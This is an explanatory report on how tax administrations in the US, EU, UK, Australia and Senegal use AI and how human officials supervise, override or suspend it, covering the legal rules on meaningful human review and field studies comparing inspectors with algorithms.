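# Human supervision of AI in tax administration: competence, seniority and the power to override

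## Where tax agencies use AI and where people check it

Tax administrations use artificial intelligence (AI) to search returns for errors and fraud, choose which taxpayers to audit, draft text for officials and answer questions from the public. People supervise these systems at two levels. An official reviews a system's output about one taxpayer and accepts or rejects it. Managers and executives decide whether the agency should run the system, and on what terms. Doing one of these jobs well does not make up for doing the other badly, because careful case officers cannot fix a model that ranks the wrong returns at the top, and a properly approved model still makes mistakes about individual people.

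### How widely agencies use it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has surveyed tax administrations about AI for about a decade. Its *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, reports that 9 percent of administrations used AI in 2016 and 69 percent in 2023, when another 24 percent were preparing to. Stenbøg's *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (2026) reports shares from 41 percent to just under 75 percent across fraud detection, risk assessment, virtual assistants, helping officials make decisions, and recommending actions. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) puts the detection of fraud and evasion first. These adoption figures are coarse, since an agency with one chatbot counts as much as one with forty fraud models.

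Counts of individual AI uses give a better idea of scale, and the United States has the most detailed counts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 126 active uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of that rise comes from late record-keeping, because 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but the IRS added them to its internal list only in 2023 or later. Most of the rise is real, since the IRS started 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025. It was still developing 77 of them. Fifty-nine of the 126 uses were for the agency's own efficiency, 43 for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 24 for services to taxpayers.

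ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the IRS had 225 AI uses in December 2025, a figure from its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA and GAO may not have counted the same things, but if they did, the inventory grew by almost four-fifths in six months. The Treasury's public list for 2025 had only 61 IRS uses, according to the trade outlet FedScoop. Federal rules let agencies withhold sensitive uses and some research, so the public sees only a fraction of what the IRS runs or builds.

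Australia's national audit office (ANAO) reported that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had 43 AI models in production on 14 May 2024, a count now more than two years old. The ATO supplied the list, and its definition of AI excludes analytics that follow fixed rules. That exclusion is defensible in computer science, but it is awkward for a supervisor because a fixed rule can hurt a taxpayer as much as a model can.

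### Four kinds of system

Rule-based automation applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as "reject the return if this number is missing". A supervisor can read the rule and compare it with the statute. The danger is that a wrong rule produces the same error in every return that meets its conditions.

Predictive models use patterns in past data, including the results of earlier audits. Many produce a risk score, a number or grade that shows how likely a return is to contain an error or fraud. A supervisor can check whether the facts of a case support its score, but he has no rule to read because nobody wrote the pattern down. Across many cases, someone can compare scores with what auditors later found, which requires a steady supply of audits. IRS officials told GAO that cuts in enforcement staff would mean fewer audits, and so less data for training new models or retraining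 old ones.

Generative AI writes text such as answers, summaries and draft letters. According to the OECD's *Tax administration*, for example, Singapore's tax authority runs a chatbot built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The supervisor has to check the text against the law and the documents in the file, because good writing is not evidence that an answer is correct.

An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal and chooses some of those steps itself. It may open, sort and summarise documents, then pass on a finished file. A supervisor therefore has to check the final text as well as which documents the agent opened, which it skipped, and what it had permission to do.

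Real systems mix these kinds. A model may score each refund claim, and a fixed rule may then hold every refund that scores above a threshold. An official who disputes a hold has to find out whether the score or the threshold was wrong.

### One return through the agency

*Filing.* Software checks a return before any official sees it. Electronic filing systems reject returns that break their rules, and some agencies use AI to fill in parts of a return or to spot errors as the taxpayer submits it. People set the rules but do not look at each return. *A Treasury watchdog flagged $977 million in questionable car loan interest deductions* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the IRS had no working check of vehicle identification numbers on returns claiming a new deduction for car loan interest, and accepted 473,361 returns with questionable claims. TIGTA, the watchdog, estimated that about $122 million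 in tax was at stake. The IRS objected that this estimate treats every deduction as improper and ignores corrections that taxpayers make themselves. Errors are expensive to correct after a return is accepted, because the IRS must generally use either an audit or its "math error" authority, which lets it fix certain mistakes without an audit. The IRS told TIGTA that this authority does not cover these claims.

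Taxpayers may also file incorrect returns because they trusted incorrect answers from IRS chat services, as Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*. The taxpayer, who signed the return, then has to correct the error.

After the IRS accepts a return, machine-learning models score its risk by checking for anomalies. The agency then compares the unusual returns with other data for signs of identity theft or fraud. A mistake either sends a refund to a thief or delays one owed to an honest taxpayer.

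GAO found that software makes decisions without human review in two of the IRS's uses of AI against fraud. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the agency had earlier marked as at risk of identity theft. The other pauses a refund when a return shows signs of identity theft, and an employee then examines the risk factors and decides whether to release the money. The pause itself is a fully automated decision, meaning one that affects a taxpayer and that no person has reviewed in that case.

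The harm from a wrong pause depends on how soon an employee reviews it. Identity theft cases, a wider group than paused refunds, show how long the wait can be. Biometric Update's *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases* describes a TIGTA sample of 114 cases closed in fiscal 2023. They took 655 days on average, including 533 before an employee was free to start. Three cases sat unassigned for more than two years, and employees resolved them the day they received them.

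*Audit selection.* The standard account of human supervision fits best when agencies choose which returns or taxpayers to examine. GAO reports that in most IRS uses for compliance and fraud, the AI supplies a risk score or a recommendation, and an official reviews it and decides whether to pursue an audit or investigation. In France, software compares aerial photographs with property declarations, and officials review the suspected mismatches.

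In Australia, none of the ATO's 43 models made fully automated decisions, but 13 included automated actions, and seven of those selected cases for compliance action, according to the ANAO. The ATO has stated that a human always makes decisions that affect its clients. Both statements can be true if selecting a case does not count as a decision that affects clients. That view has some merit because selection does not change anyone's tax bill, but it does oblige the person selected to find records, answer letters and perhaps pay an adviser, even when the agency ends up changing nothing.

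Officials who review only flagged returns can catch false alarms, but they never see the bad returns that the model scored as safe. To find those, an agency has to examine some returns that no model picked out, which takes auditors away from other work. The IRS went from 27,217 auditors and collectors to 19,612 in one year, according to El Cronista's *If you owe the IRS, Tuesday’s vote won’t save your paycheck*. With so few staff, a pointless audit also displaces one that would have brought in tax.

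*Assessment.* An auditor now reads the taxpayer's records and works out what tax is due. An error can make the taxpayer pay too much or leave the treasury with too little. So far, AI has mostly influenced which files reach the auditor, but it may soon influence what those files contain. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* describes a pilot that Jim Clifford, an IRS director, presented in November 2026. The AI agent would read and summarise the taxpayer's reply to a fraud query, build the case and pass it to an employee for a decision. Clifford called this clerical work and said people would still make the judgments. He gave no date for deployment.

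The division may not hold, because choosing what belongs in a summary is itself a judgment, and the employee may never learn of a page that the agent left out. Kerry Thornhill's central question in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) is what the agency must keep so that the taxpayer can ask what is missing. An employee who has the original letter can check the summary against it, but this takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

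*Penalty.* Software can calculate a penalty for late filing from a date and an amount. A penalty for carelessness or fraud depends on what the taxpayer knew and how hard they tried to get things right. An official should judge this, because it can rarely be determined from the figures on a return. For many penalties, US law also requires a supervisor's written approval. If the underlying assessment is wrong, the taxpayer may pay both tax they don't owe and a penalty on it. Failing to penalise a real offence loses the treasury money and weakens deterrence.

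*Collection.* El Cronista reports that the IRS collected $81.8 billion in unpaid bills in fiscal 2025, most of it through automated letters that need few workers. A Brazilian programme used AI to match the tone and message of such letters to the taxpayer's profile. Before the IRS takes part of someone's wages, it must send a final warning and wait at least 30 days. A request for a hearing in that time puts the seizure on hold. A taxpayer who moved house and never saw the letter can lose part of every paycheck until he has paid the debt or the IRS stops. Errors in the taxpayer's favour leave tax uncollected.

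On appeal, a person reviews what the agency did. Brazil uses AI to group similar tax appeals and to suggest text to the officers who handle them, according to the OECD. Grouping helps with a backlog, but one badly chosen paragraph can then appear in many decisions, and a case with an unusual fact may be grouped with cases that lack it. As a result, a taxpayer may lose a good appeal, or the treasury may lose a sound assessment.

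### The supervising positions

The reviewer is the official closest to the AI's output and checks it in individual cases, before or after it takes effect. Reviewers include auditors who see a risk score and employees who release paused refunds. Their team manager assigns cases, sets the pace, takes the doubtful cases and samples finished work. A manager can see patterns that no single reviewer can, for example that one team rejects a fifth of a model's recommendations while another rejects none.

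The accountable official is the manager or executive who approves an AI system for use, accepts its risks and answers for its results. An executive in this role may never open a taxpayer's file, just as the reviewer may never see the model's test results. GAO reports that business unit leaders at the IRS are responsible for how each AI use operates and what it achieves, and that the business unit approves it for operation. The agency's Chief Data and Analytics Officer is its Responsible AI Official and oversees the governance team. The ATO named its Chief Data Officer as accountable official in November 2024, under a government-wide policy that requires every agency to designate one.

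The last role is the independent assurer, who checks the system and its paperwork but neither built the system nor depends on its output. The IRS set up an internal team for this in 2024 and suspended its role in March 2025. In February 2026 it brought back expert review for high-impact AI, the US federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or significant effect. Outside bodies do similar work. ExecutiveGov reports that TIGTA examined five high-impact uses that help the IRS select its workload and found no documented impact assessment for two of them.

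### Override, suspension and the timing of a check

An override is a human decision to reject, change or reverse an AI output in a single case, as when an auditor declines to open a recommended audit or an employee releases a refund that the software had paused. It helps one taxpayer but leaves the system unchanged, so the next person with the same facts gets the same result. A suspension is a human decision to stop a whole AI system or one of its uses. It affects everyone at once, including the people the system was protecting. If an agency switches off a faulty fraud filter, for example, it may send refunds to thieves until it has a replacement. Overrides can supply the evidence for a suspension if someone counts them and asks for the reasons.

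Supervisors can check an output before it takes effect or afterwards. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, but every case has to wait for a person. Checking afterwards lets the system act at once, but the taxpayer or the treasury bears any mistake until somebody finds it. The better choice depends largely on what the agency can undo. It can release a paused refund, where the main harm is the delay, but money it has already paid to a thief is much harder to recover.

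A check beforehand achieves little if the official approves whatever appears on the screen. Lawyers and regulators therefore distinguish meaningful human involvement, in which a person can and does influence the decision, from a formal sign-off. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can unintentionally turn a meaningful check into a formal sign-off.

Missed checks are harder to notice when they come after the AI has acted, because the system keeps running without them. IRS voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, according to GAO. That is far too many for staff to read, so supervisors have to rely on samples and user reports. One IRS chatbot ends its sessions with a two-question survey and a message saying the agency is collecting the answers to improve its service. The trade outlet MeriTalk reports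 that when TIGTA asked for the results, IRS officials replied that they neither collect nor review them.

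## What the law requires of a human check

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all allow tax agencies to fully automate some decisions. They differ on which decisions need a person, and on what that person must know and be able to do. In Europe and Britain, the main rules come from data protection law and give taxpayers rights. The most detailed American rules are instructions from the White House budget office to federal agencies, and taxpayers cannot enforce them.

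### Fully automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A tax assessment qualifies because it creates a debt. The right covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as those made by machine-learning models. Only natural persons hold the right, so a sole trader can rely on it but a company cannot.

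A tax agency can still automate such a decision if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the taxpayer. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as one purpose of such laws. Article 23 also lets countries restrict the right itself for important public interests, including taxation, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. How much an agency may automate therefore depends largely on its country's tax statute. Germany's tax code, for instance, permits fully automated assessments and sets conditions for the risk management systems that send some returns to officials.

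Article 22 of the GDPR protects taxpayers less firmly than bank customers. It guarantees the right to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the result when an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent. If the decision rests on a statute, the article leaves the choice of safeguards to the legislature. The preamble recommends human intervention in every case, but it only guides interpretation.

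The article does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. European data protection authorities tried to fill this gap in joint guidelines, which they revised in 2018. They expect the reviewer to have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and to consider all the relevant data. On this reading, a clerk who reads each assessment carefully but can only release it, not change it, does not count as human involvement. A senior official who sees only the score does not count either. The guidelines do not bind courts, but an agency that ignores them takes a risk.

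### When a risk score is already the decision

Tax agencies usually describe a risk score as advice to an official, who then decides. A December 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes it legally riskier to rely on that description.

The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA had supplied a poor score. The applicant asked what the score was based on, and SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to agree, carry out or end a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only informed the lenders, who took the decisions themselves. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led to a refusal almost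 every time.

The Court also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to question a lender who did not know how SCHUFA had worked out the score, and SCHUFA would have no obligations under Article 22.

That argument is weaker inside a tax agency, which both calculates the score and acts on it, so the taxpayer has one authority to hold responsible. But the Court's broad understanding of "decision" does not require two organisations, so the ruling probably covers a tax score that officials follow almost automatically, at least where the result is serious enough. An official's signature at the end of the process would then no longer take the case out of Article 22, and the agency would need a statute that authorises the scoring and protects the taxpayer.

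SCHUFA fits best where officials refuse refunds based on a score, because a refusal has a legal effect. Audit selection is a harder case, which SCHUFA does not settle. The taxpayer has to argue that the burden of an audit is a significant effect. In countries where the agency opens an audit with a binding order, the taxpayer can add that the order has a legal effect. The agency can reply that the score only determines where an official starts looking, and that the official decides the tax on the evidence.

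The test depends on how officials behave, which an organisation chart cannot prove. If officials review 1,000 refund claims flagged by a model and refuse 985, they may have relied on the score, or they may have read each file and found that the model was usually right. The Court set no percentage, and a test based on a percentage alone would penalise agencies for having accurate models. An agency that wants to rely on its officials' judgment needs some evidence of what they looked at before they agreed with the model.

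### What the AI Act expects of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes the overseer in more detail than the GDPR does, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (the organisation that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in a particular case, and to stop the system. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the controls can vary with the risk.

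Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A tax agency that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, and owes both sets of duties. Each set is of little use without the other, because an official needs a system that shows more than a grade and lets him reject it, as well as a manager who allows him to do so.

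These articles probably do not apply to most AI systems used in tax administration. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has no entry for tax. The closest entry is law enforcement, which includes tools that profile people in the course of detecting or investigating crimes. Recital 59, in the preamble, excludes from that category AI "specifically intended" for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities. A model that ranks VAT returns for civil audits is therefore not high-risk on that ground.

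This distinction makes sense because a criminal conviction does more harm than a tax adjustment. But tax agencies do not always keep administrative and criminal work separate. Some have their own criminal investigators, who can count as a law enforcement authority under the Act. If the model that ranks returns for audit also picks out suspects for these investigators, the agency can hardly claim that it intended the model only for administrative work.

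Other tax agency systems may be high-risk for reasons unconnected with crime. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Some tax agencies pay tax credits that serve much the same purpose. The annex also covers AI that monitors employees' performance or allocates their work according to their behaviour or personal traits. This could include a system that assigns cases to auditors. A listed system can avoid the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Using personal data to score an individual's likely behaviour will usually count as profiling.

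Under these articles, an official who checks a model's advice on reclaiming a family's tax credit may be legally entitled to training and authority, but a colleague who checks a similar model's audit recommendations is not.

Even the high-risk duties do not apply yet. For the uses in Annex III, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, which matters little to tax, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

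Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader because it is not limited to high-risk systems. The original version, which applied from February 2025, required every provider and deployer to do its best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would replace this with a duty on the Commission and the member states to encourage such training. Under the proposal, a tax agency without high-risk systems would have no duty under the Act to train its reviewers. An agency would need to check the enacted wording before treating training as optional.

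### The United Kingdom: who counts as the decision-maker

British tax statutes often give a power to "an officer", and taxpayers have used that word to challenge notices sent by computer. Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* blocked most of these challenges. It provides that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, may do as a body anything that an officer may do under tax legislation, with or without a computer. Parliament made the section retrospective, except for taxpayers who had already won their cases.

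The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) shows how much this changed. Marano did not file his 2012–13 return on time, and HMRC's penalties included one of £574,422. HMRC's evidence was mainly computer records and did not explain what any officer had done. A lower tribunal held that this would have been too little under the earlier case law, and Marano would have won. Under section 103, HMRC had to prove only that the notices came from HMRC, so he lost.

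The judges did not extend this to AI. Lady Justice Asplin wrote that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", and the court left open whether the section permits a process with no human involvement. Her remark may not bind later courts, because the outcome did not depend on AI and both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves. Some tax lawyers had read the section the other way. Manning, Lloyd and Jackson described it in *Section 103* (2020) as retrospective legislation for HMRC to use AI. Jesse Norman, the minister responsible, had called it a technical measure that merely clarified the law (debate in TheyWorkForYou, *HMRC*, 2020).

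In *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a paper for the Tax Law Review Committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Nathwani (2024) argues that the law needs to separate mechanical decisions from discretionary ones. Charging the £100 penalty for a late return is mechanical, while opening an enquiry or deciding how far a taxpayer's disclosure should reduce a penalty is discretionary. Several of the discretionary powers depend on an officer's opinion or on what the officer has reason to believe, and Nathwani points to doubts about whether a computer can have either.

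Nathwani argues that adding an official afterwards does not fully solve the problem, because if a machine-learning model is opaque, the official who explains its decision can only reconstruct the reasons. He therefore wants Parliament to authorise AI expressly and to give taxpayers safeguards they can enforce in court, either in tax-specific AI legislation or in an HMRC AI Charter. The safeguards would include testing before deployment, annual audits, and telling taxpayers when AI is used in decisions that directly affect them.

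Section 103 is hard to read as covering only mechanical work, because one of the powers it lists is the determination of penalties under section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970. As Nathwani himself notes, section 100 lets an officer set the amount that is correct or appropriate "in his opinion". Parliament therefore let HMRC use computers for at least one power that involves judgment. If anything, this strengthens the case for safeguards, because section 103 contains none.

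HMRC's Professional Standards Committee, an advisory body, discussed the paper in January 2025, which is the closest HMRC came to replying. HMRC (2025) reported in its summary of the meeting that members considered HMRC "a long way" from using AI in the way the paper described. Members also heard that many of the paper's suggestions, such as technical standards and extensive testing, were already in place. Nathwani replied in Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025) that HMRC has not published its internal checklists, and that taxpayers have no proper redress if staff ignore them.

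He also reported that HMRC was already using AI to assess risk when taxpayers file returns or claim repayments. HMRC's reply concerns AI that takes decisions, and it is reassuring only if officers do not simply follow the risk assessments. The committee has since discussed an AI Assurance and Ethics framework, which HMRC (2025) describes as a way to ensure ethical and transparent use. HMRC (2026) reports that in April 2026 the committee heard a proposal to give the benefit of the doubt to people who question AI output. Taxpayers cannot enforce either measure, because the framework is internal and the proposal was made in a presentation.

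### Meaningful human involvement in British data protection law

Until February 2026 the UK had its own, very similar version of the GDPR's Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that most people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. The stricter rules now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

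A British agency may automate a significant decision if it informs the taxpayer, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention. That intervention can come after the decision, when the taxpayer asks for it. A taxpayer who does not understand the letter about the decision, or who gives up, may never get a human check.

These safeguards apply only if the decision was solely automated, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines as having "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, so an officer who depends on a risk score will find it harder to show that his involvement was meaningful. The Act does not mention the officer's competence or rank, but it lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a certain kind of check counts or does not count. The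 Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services, requiring only that a person have an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. This difference suggests that an unused opportunity is not enough in tax cases.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, is trying to make the test more precise. In March it published a draft of its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a later statutory code. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the draft test as requiring a reviewer to have real authority, understand the output and be able to override it. LOTI and Shoosmiths' report on automated decisions in the UK, *Humans in the lead* (2026), adds that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

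The ICO's draft guidance excludes systems that merely apply rules a person has already set, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, so it seems to exclude some simple tax automation, such as the £100 late-filing penalty. A machine-learning score is different, especially as the ICO gives "decision" a broad meaning, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*.

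The draft also notes that the same action, such as freezing a bank account, can be trivial for one person and serious for another. Holding a refund is similar, because one taxpayer may hardly notice while another needs the money for rent. If an organisation cannot reliably tell such people apart, the ICO encourages it to apply the safeguards to everyone. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

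### High-impact AI in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train and assess the operators, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document their compliance. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless it has a waiver.

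The memorandum requires "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI" so that they can "interpret and act on the AI's output and manage associated risks". The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI would not be enough for someone who reads refund scores. The memorandum leaves the frequency to the agency and sets no pass mark.

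The rule on oversight is vaguer. Agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", and where practicable the system must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. The memorandum does not define "suitable" or state that the person who sees an output may reject it, although "intervention" would mean little if nobody could. Affected people should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and agencies may use their existing appeals process for this. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a taxpayer cannot challenge an audit merely because the auditor had no training.

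All of this applies only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that affects an interest named in the memorandum, such as civil rights, privacy or access to government services. The Office of Management and Budget lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and audit selection is not among them. The IRS (2026) extends the presumption to AI that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer faces an audit, or which parts of a return the audit covers, in the AI policy it added to its manual in February 2026.

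That broad presumption is only a starting point. The accountable official must then apply the narrower definition, and may conclude that the AI influences the choice of audits without being a principal basis for it. For example, if a model ranks returns and an experienced auditor reads each file before choosing, the official can argue that the choice rests on the auditor's reading. The official must record the reasons for the conclusion, and an internal board makes the final decision.

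The argument is weaker if the auditor sees only the top-ranked returns, because the model's ranking has then already determined who might face an audit, even if the auditor rejects half of those returns. The definition also refers to "a" principal basis, which allows for more than one. And the Office of Management and Budget makes clear that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision.

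A human check that appears strong also makes it easier to argue that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision, and so to exempt the system from the rules that require training and oversight. The IRS could exempt a model on the grounds that its auditors exercise independent judgment, and M-25-21 would then not require it to train them or check that their judgment is independent. An official who makes this argument should first have to show evidence that the auditors exercise such judgment.

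### Competence, rank and override compared

| Rules | Competence | Rank or authority | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in guidelines: competence to change the decision | Only in guidelines: authority to change the decision | National law sets the safeguards for decisions under a tax statute |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" authority | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output |
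| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Only in draft guidance: understanding of the output | Only in draft guidance: real authority | Taxpayer can obtain human intervention after a solely automated decision |
| M-25-21, high-impact AI only | Periodic, system-specific training and assessment | Officials who accept the risk; nothing on operators' rank | "Intervention" required, but no express power to reject an output |

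Only the AI Act expressly covers all three, and its high-risk duties apply to few tax systems and start at the end of 2027. None of these rules specifies a grade for the reviewer. That is sensible up to a point, because a junior specialist may understand a score better than the director. But it leaves each agency to decide whether the person with the knowledge also has the power to act on it.

The rules also set no caseload above which an official's involvement stops being meaningful. An agency could give a trained official full authority and 300 cases a day without exceeding any defined limit. The rules also don't expressly protect an official who overrides the model against his manager's wishes.

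The law is also weak on software that follows only rules written by people. The AI Act and M-25-21 do not cover it, and the ICO's draft takes a similar approach. The GDPR does cover it in the EU, but taxpayers elsewhere have to rely mainly on ordinary tax appeals.

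## How well people catch a machine's errors

The legal rules on human checks assume that an official with enough training and authority will notice when an AI output is wrong. Field studies and experiments have tested parts of that assumption, with widely varying results. Tax inspectors in Senegal chose better audits than an algorithm did, while most judges in an American city corrected an algorithm no better than chance.

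A reviewer's performance can be measured by the detection rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs he corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of right outputs he wrongly changes. Suppose a model flags 100 returns, 20 of them wrongly, and a reviewer drops 30 flags, 12 of which were wrong. His detection rate is 60 percent (12 of 20) and his false override rate is 22.5 percent (18 of 80). Although he caught most of the model's mistakes, 26 of the 100 decisions are now wrong (8 missed errors and 18 wrong overrides), compared with 20 if he had accepted every flag.

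To calculate either rate, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong. In tax, this usually requires an audit, and agencies audit few returns. Most studies therefore use a substitute for the correct answers, and the quality of that substitute matters as much as the sample size.

### Audit selection in Senegal

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose which firms to audit. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the tax authority then let a risk score choose some of the firms. Inspectors picked half the firms for full audits, which teams carry out at the firm's premises, and the score picked the other half. Each also picked an equal share of the desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, and the researchers drew the small remainder at random. The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms in seven tax centres.

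The score was a formula, not a machine-learning model. It compared each firm's declarations with outside data, such as customs records and government payments, and checked whether its figures were unusual for its size and trade. The researchers set the weights by judgment because Senegal had few digital records of past audits to train a model on, and because they wanted inspectors to understand the result.

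In the latest figures, inspectors outperformed an algorithm at selecting audits. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to conduct the audits the algorithm selected than those they selected themselves, and that the algorithm's audits detected 47 percent less evasion. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

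The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Bachas and colleagues put it at 18 points and 89 percent, and their 2022 analysis of partial data found no clear difference in the amounts that inspectors demanded. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a World Bank team has since confirmed that the code produces the published results. This check makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not test the study's design.

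The experiment compared how well people and an algorithm choose audits, so it did not measure how often people catch the algorithm's errors. But inspectors did something close to overriding the algorithm by leaving some of its cases unopened. They knew which cases were the algorithm's because the researchers had marked them "New methods", and taking them on did nothing for their pay or career prospects. In the 2022 data, inspectors avoided the algorithm's cases even when the firms were as large as those they had picked themselves.

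Nobody can tell whether the inspectors were right to skip these audits, because the audits that could have revealed evasion never took place. The inspectors may have recognised hopeless cases, or they may have preferred firms they already knew. They may also have put less effort into the algorithm's cases, which would make the algorithm look worse than it was.

The 2022 analysis suggests that inspectors' judgment is more useful when there is no outside data on a firm. In those cases, their audits were more likely than the algorithm's to uncover evasion. The algorithm did better when such data existed, but that was true for only about 28 percent of taxpayers.

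### Property values in Dakar

Another experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied the country's first digital property tax census, which covered over 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar. In a random half of the neighbourhoods, officials valued each property by their own judgment. In the other half, an algorithm valued each property using satellite images and details that officials recorded on site. For these same neighbourhoods, the researchers also calculated the values an algorithm would give using only remote data. They compared all three sets of values with certified real estate assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

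The officials' valuations were far from the assessors'. The algorithm that used the officials' observations reduced the gap by 45 percent, and the purely remote algorithm, which used no input from them, reduced it by 56 percent. The remote algorithm had looked weaker during development. It did better because officials had entered wrong details about the properties, which made the other algorithm less accurate.

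Owners of expensive property gained most from the officials' mistakes. Under the tax code, the most valuable fifth of properties should have faced an effective rate of 8.6 percent. The officials' valuations brought this down to 1.7 percent, while the remote algorithm would have produced 6.6 percent.

To test whether corruption explained the low valuations, Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties in an exercise where nobody could profit from a low figure. The officials again undervalued the expensive properties. The researchers conclude that the officials did not know enough about property values, and that collusion with owners was not the main cause.

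The officials were still less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties. Their accuracy on these properties came closer to the algorithm's when they had met the owner or when the property was rented. The researchers suggest that an agency worried about overcharging poor owners should let officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the algorithm for the rest.

The researchers used the assessors' valuations both to build the algorithms and to judge them, which could bias the comparison. The algorithms still performed better when the researchers tested them on properties kept out of the calibration, and when they rebuilt them from survey data. But no official saw an algorithm's valuation and then decided whether to accept it, so this study cannot show how often officials catch an algorithm's errors either.

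The two Senegalese results are compatible because the staff and the algorithms had different information to work with in each case. The audit inspectors were skilled specialists, and the formula they were compared with was weighted by hand and used patchy data. The census officials had no reliable prices to go by, and the algorithm they were compared with was built on 4,916 professional valuations. An agency therefore has to compare its own staff with its own model on each task before it decides whether staff should correct the model's output or the model should be used to correct theirs.

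Richer data may help the algorithm in audit selection too. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used past tax returns and audits of Italian sole proprietors to estimate that replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. This estimate would hold in practice only if auditors worked the new cases as hard as the old ones.

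A model can also be right about a taxpayer but of little use to the official. In one Indian state, machine learning accurately identified ghost firms, businesses that exist only on paper, but this did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, attributes this to models trained on signs of fraud that do not match the violations officials can act on. An official who drops a case flagged by such a model may seem to have overridden it wrongly, even though his decision was legally sensible.

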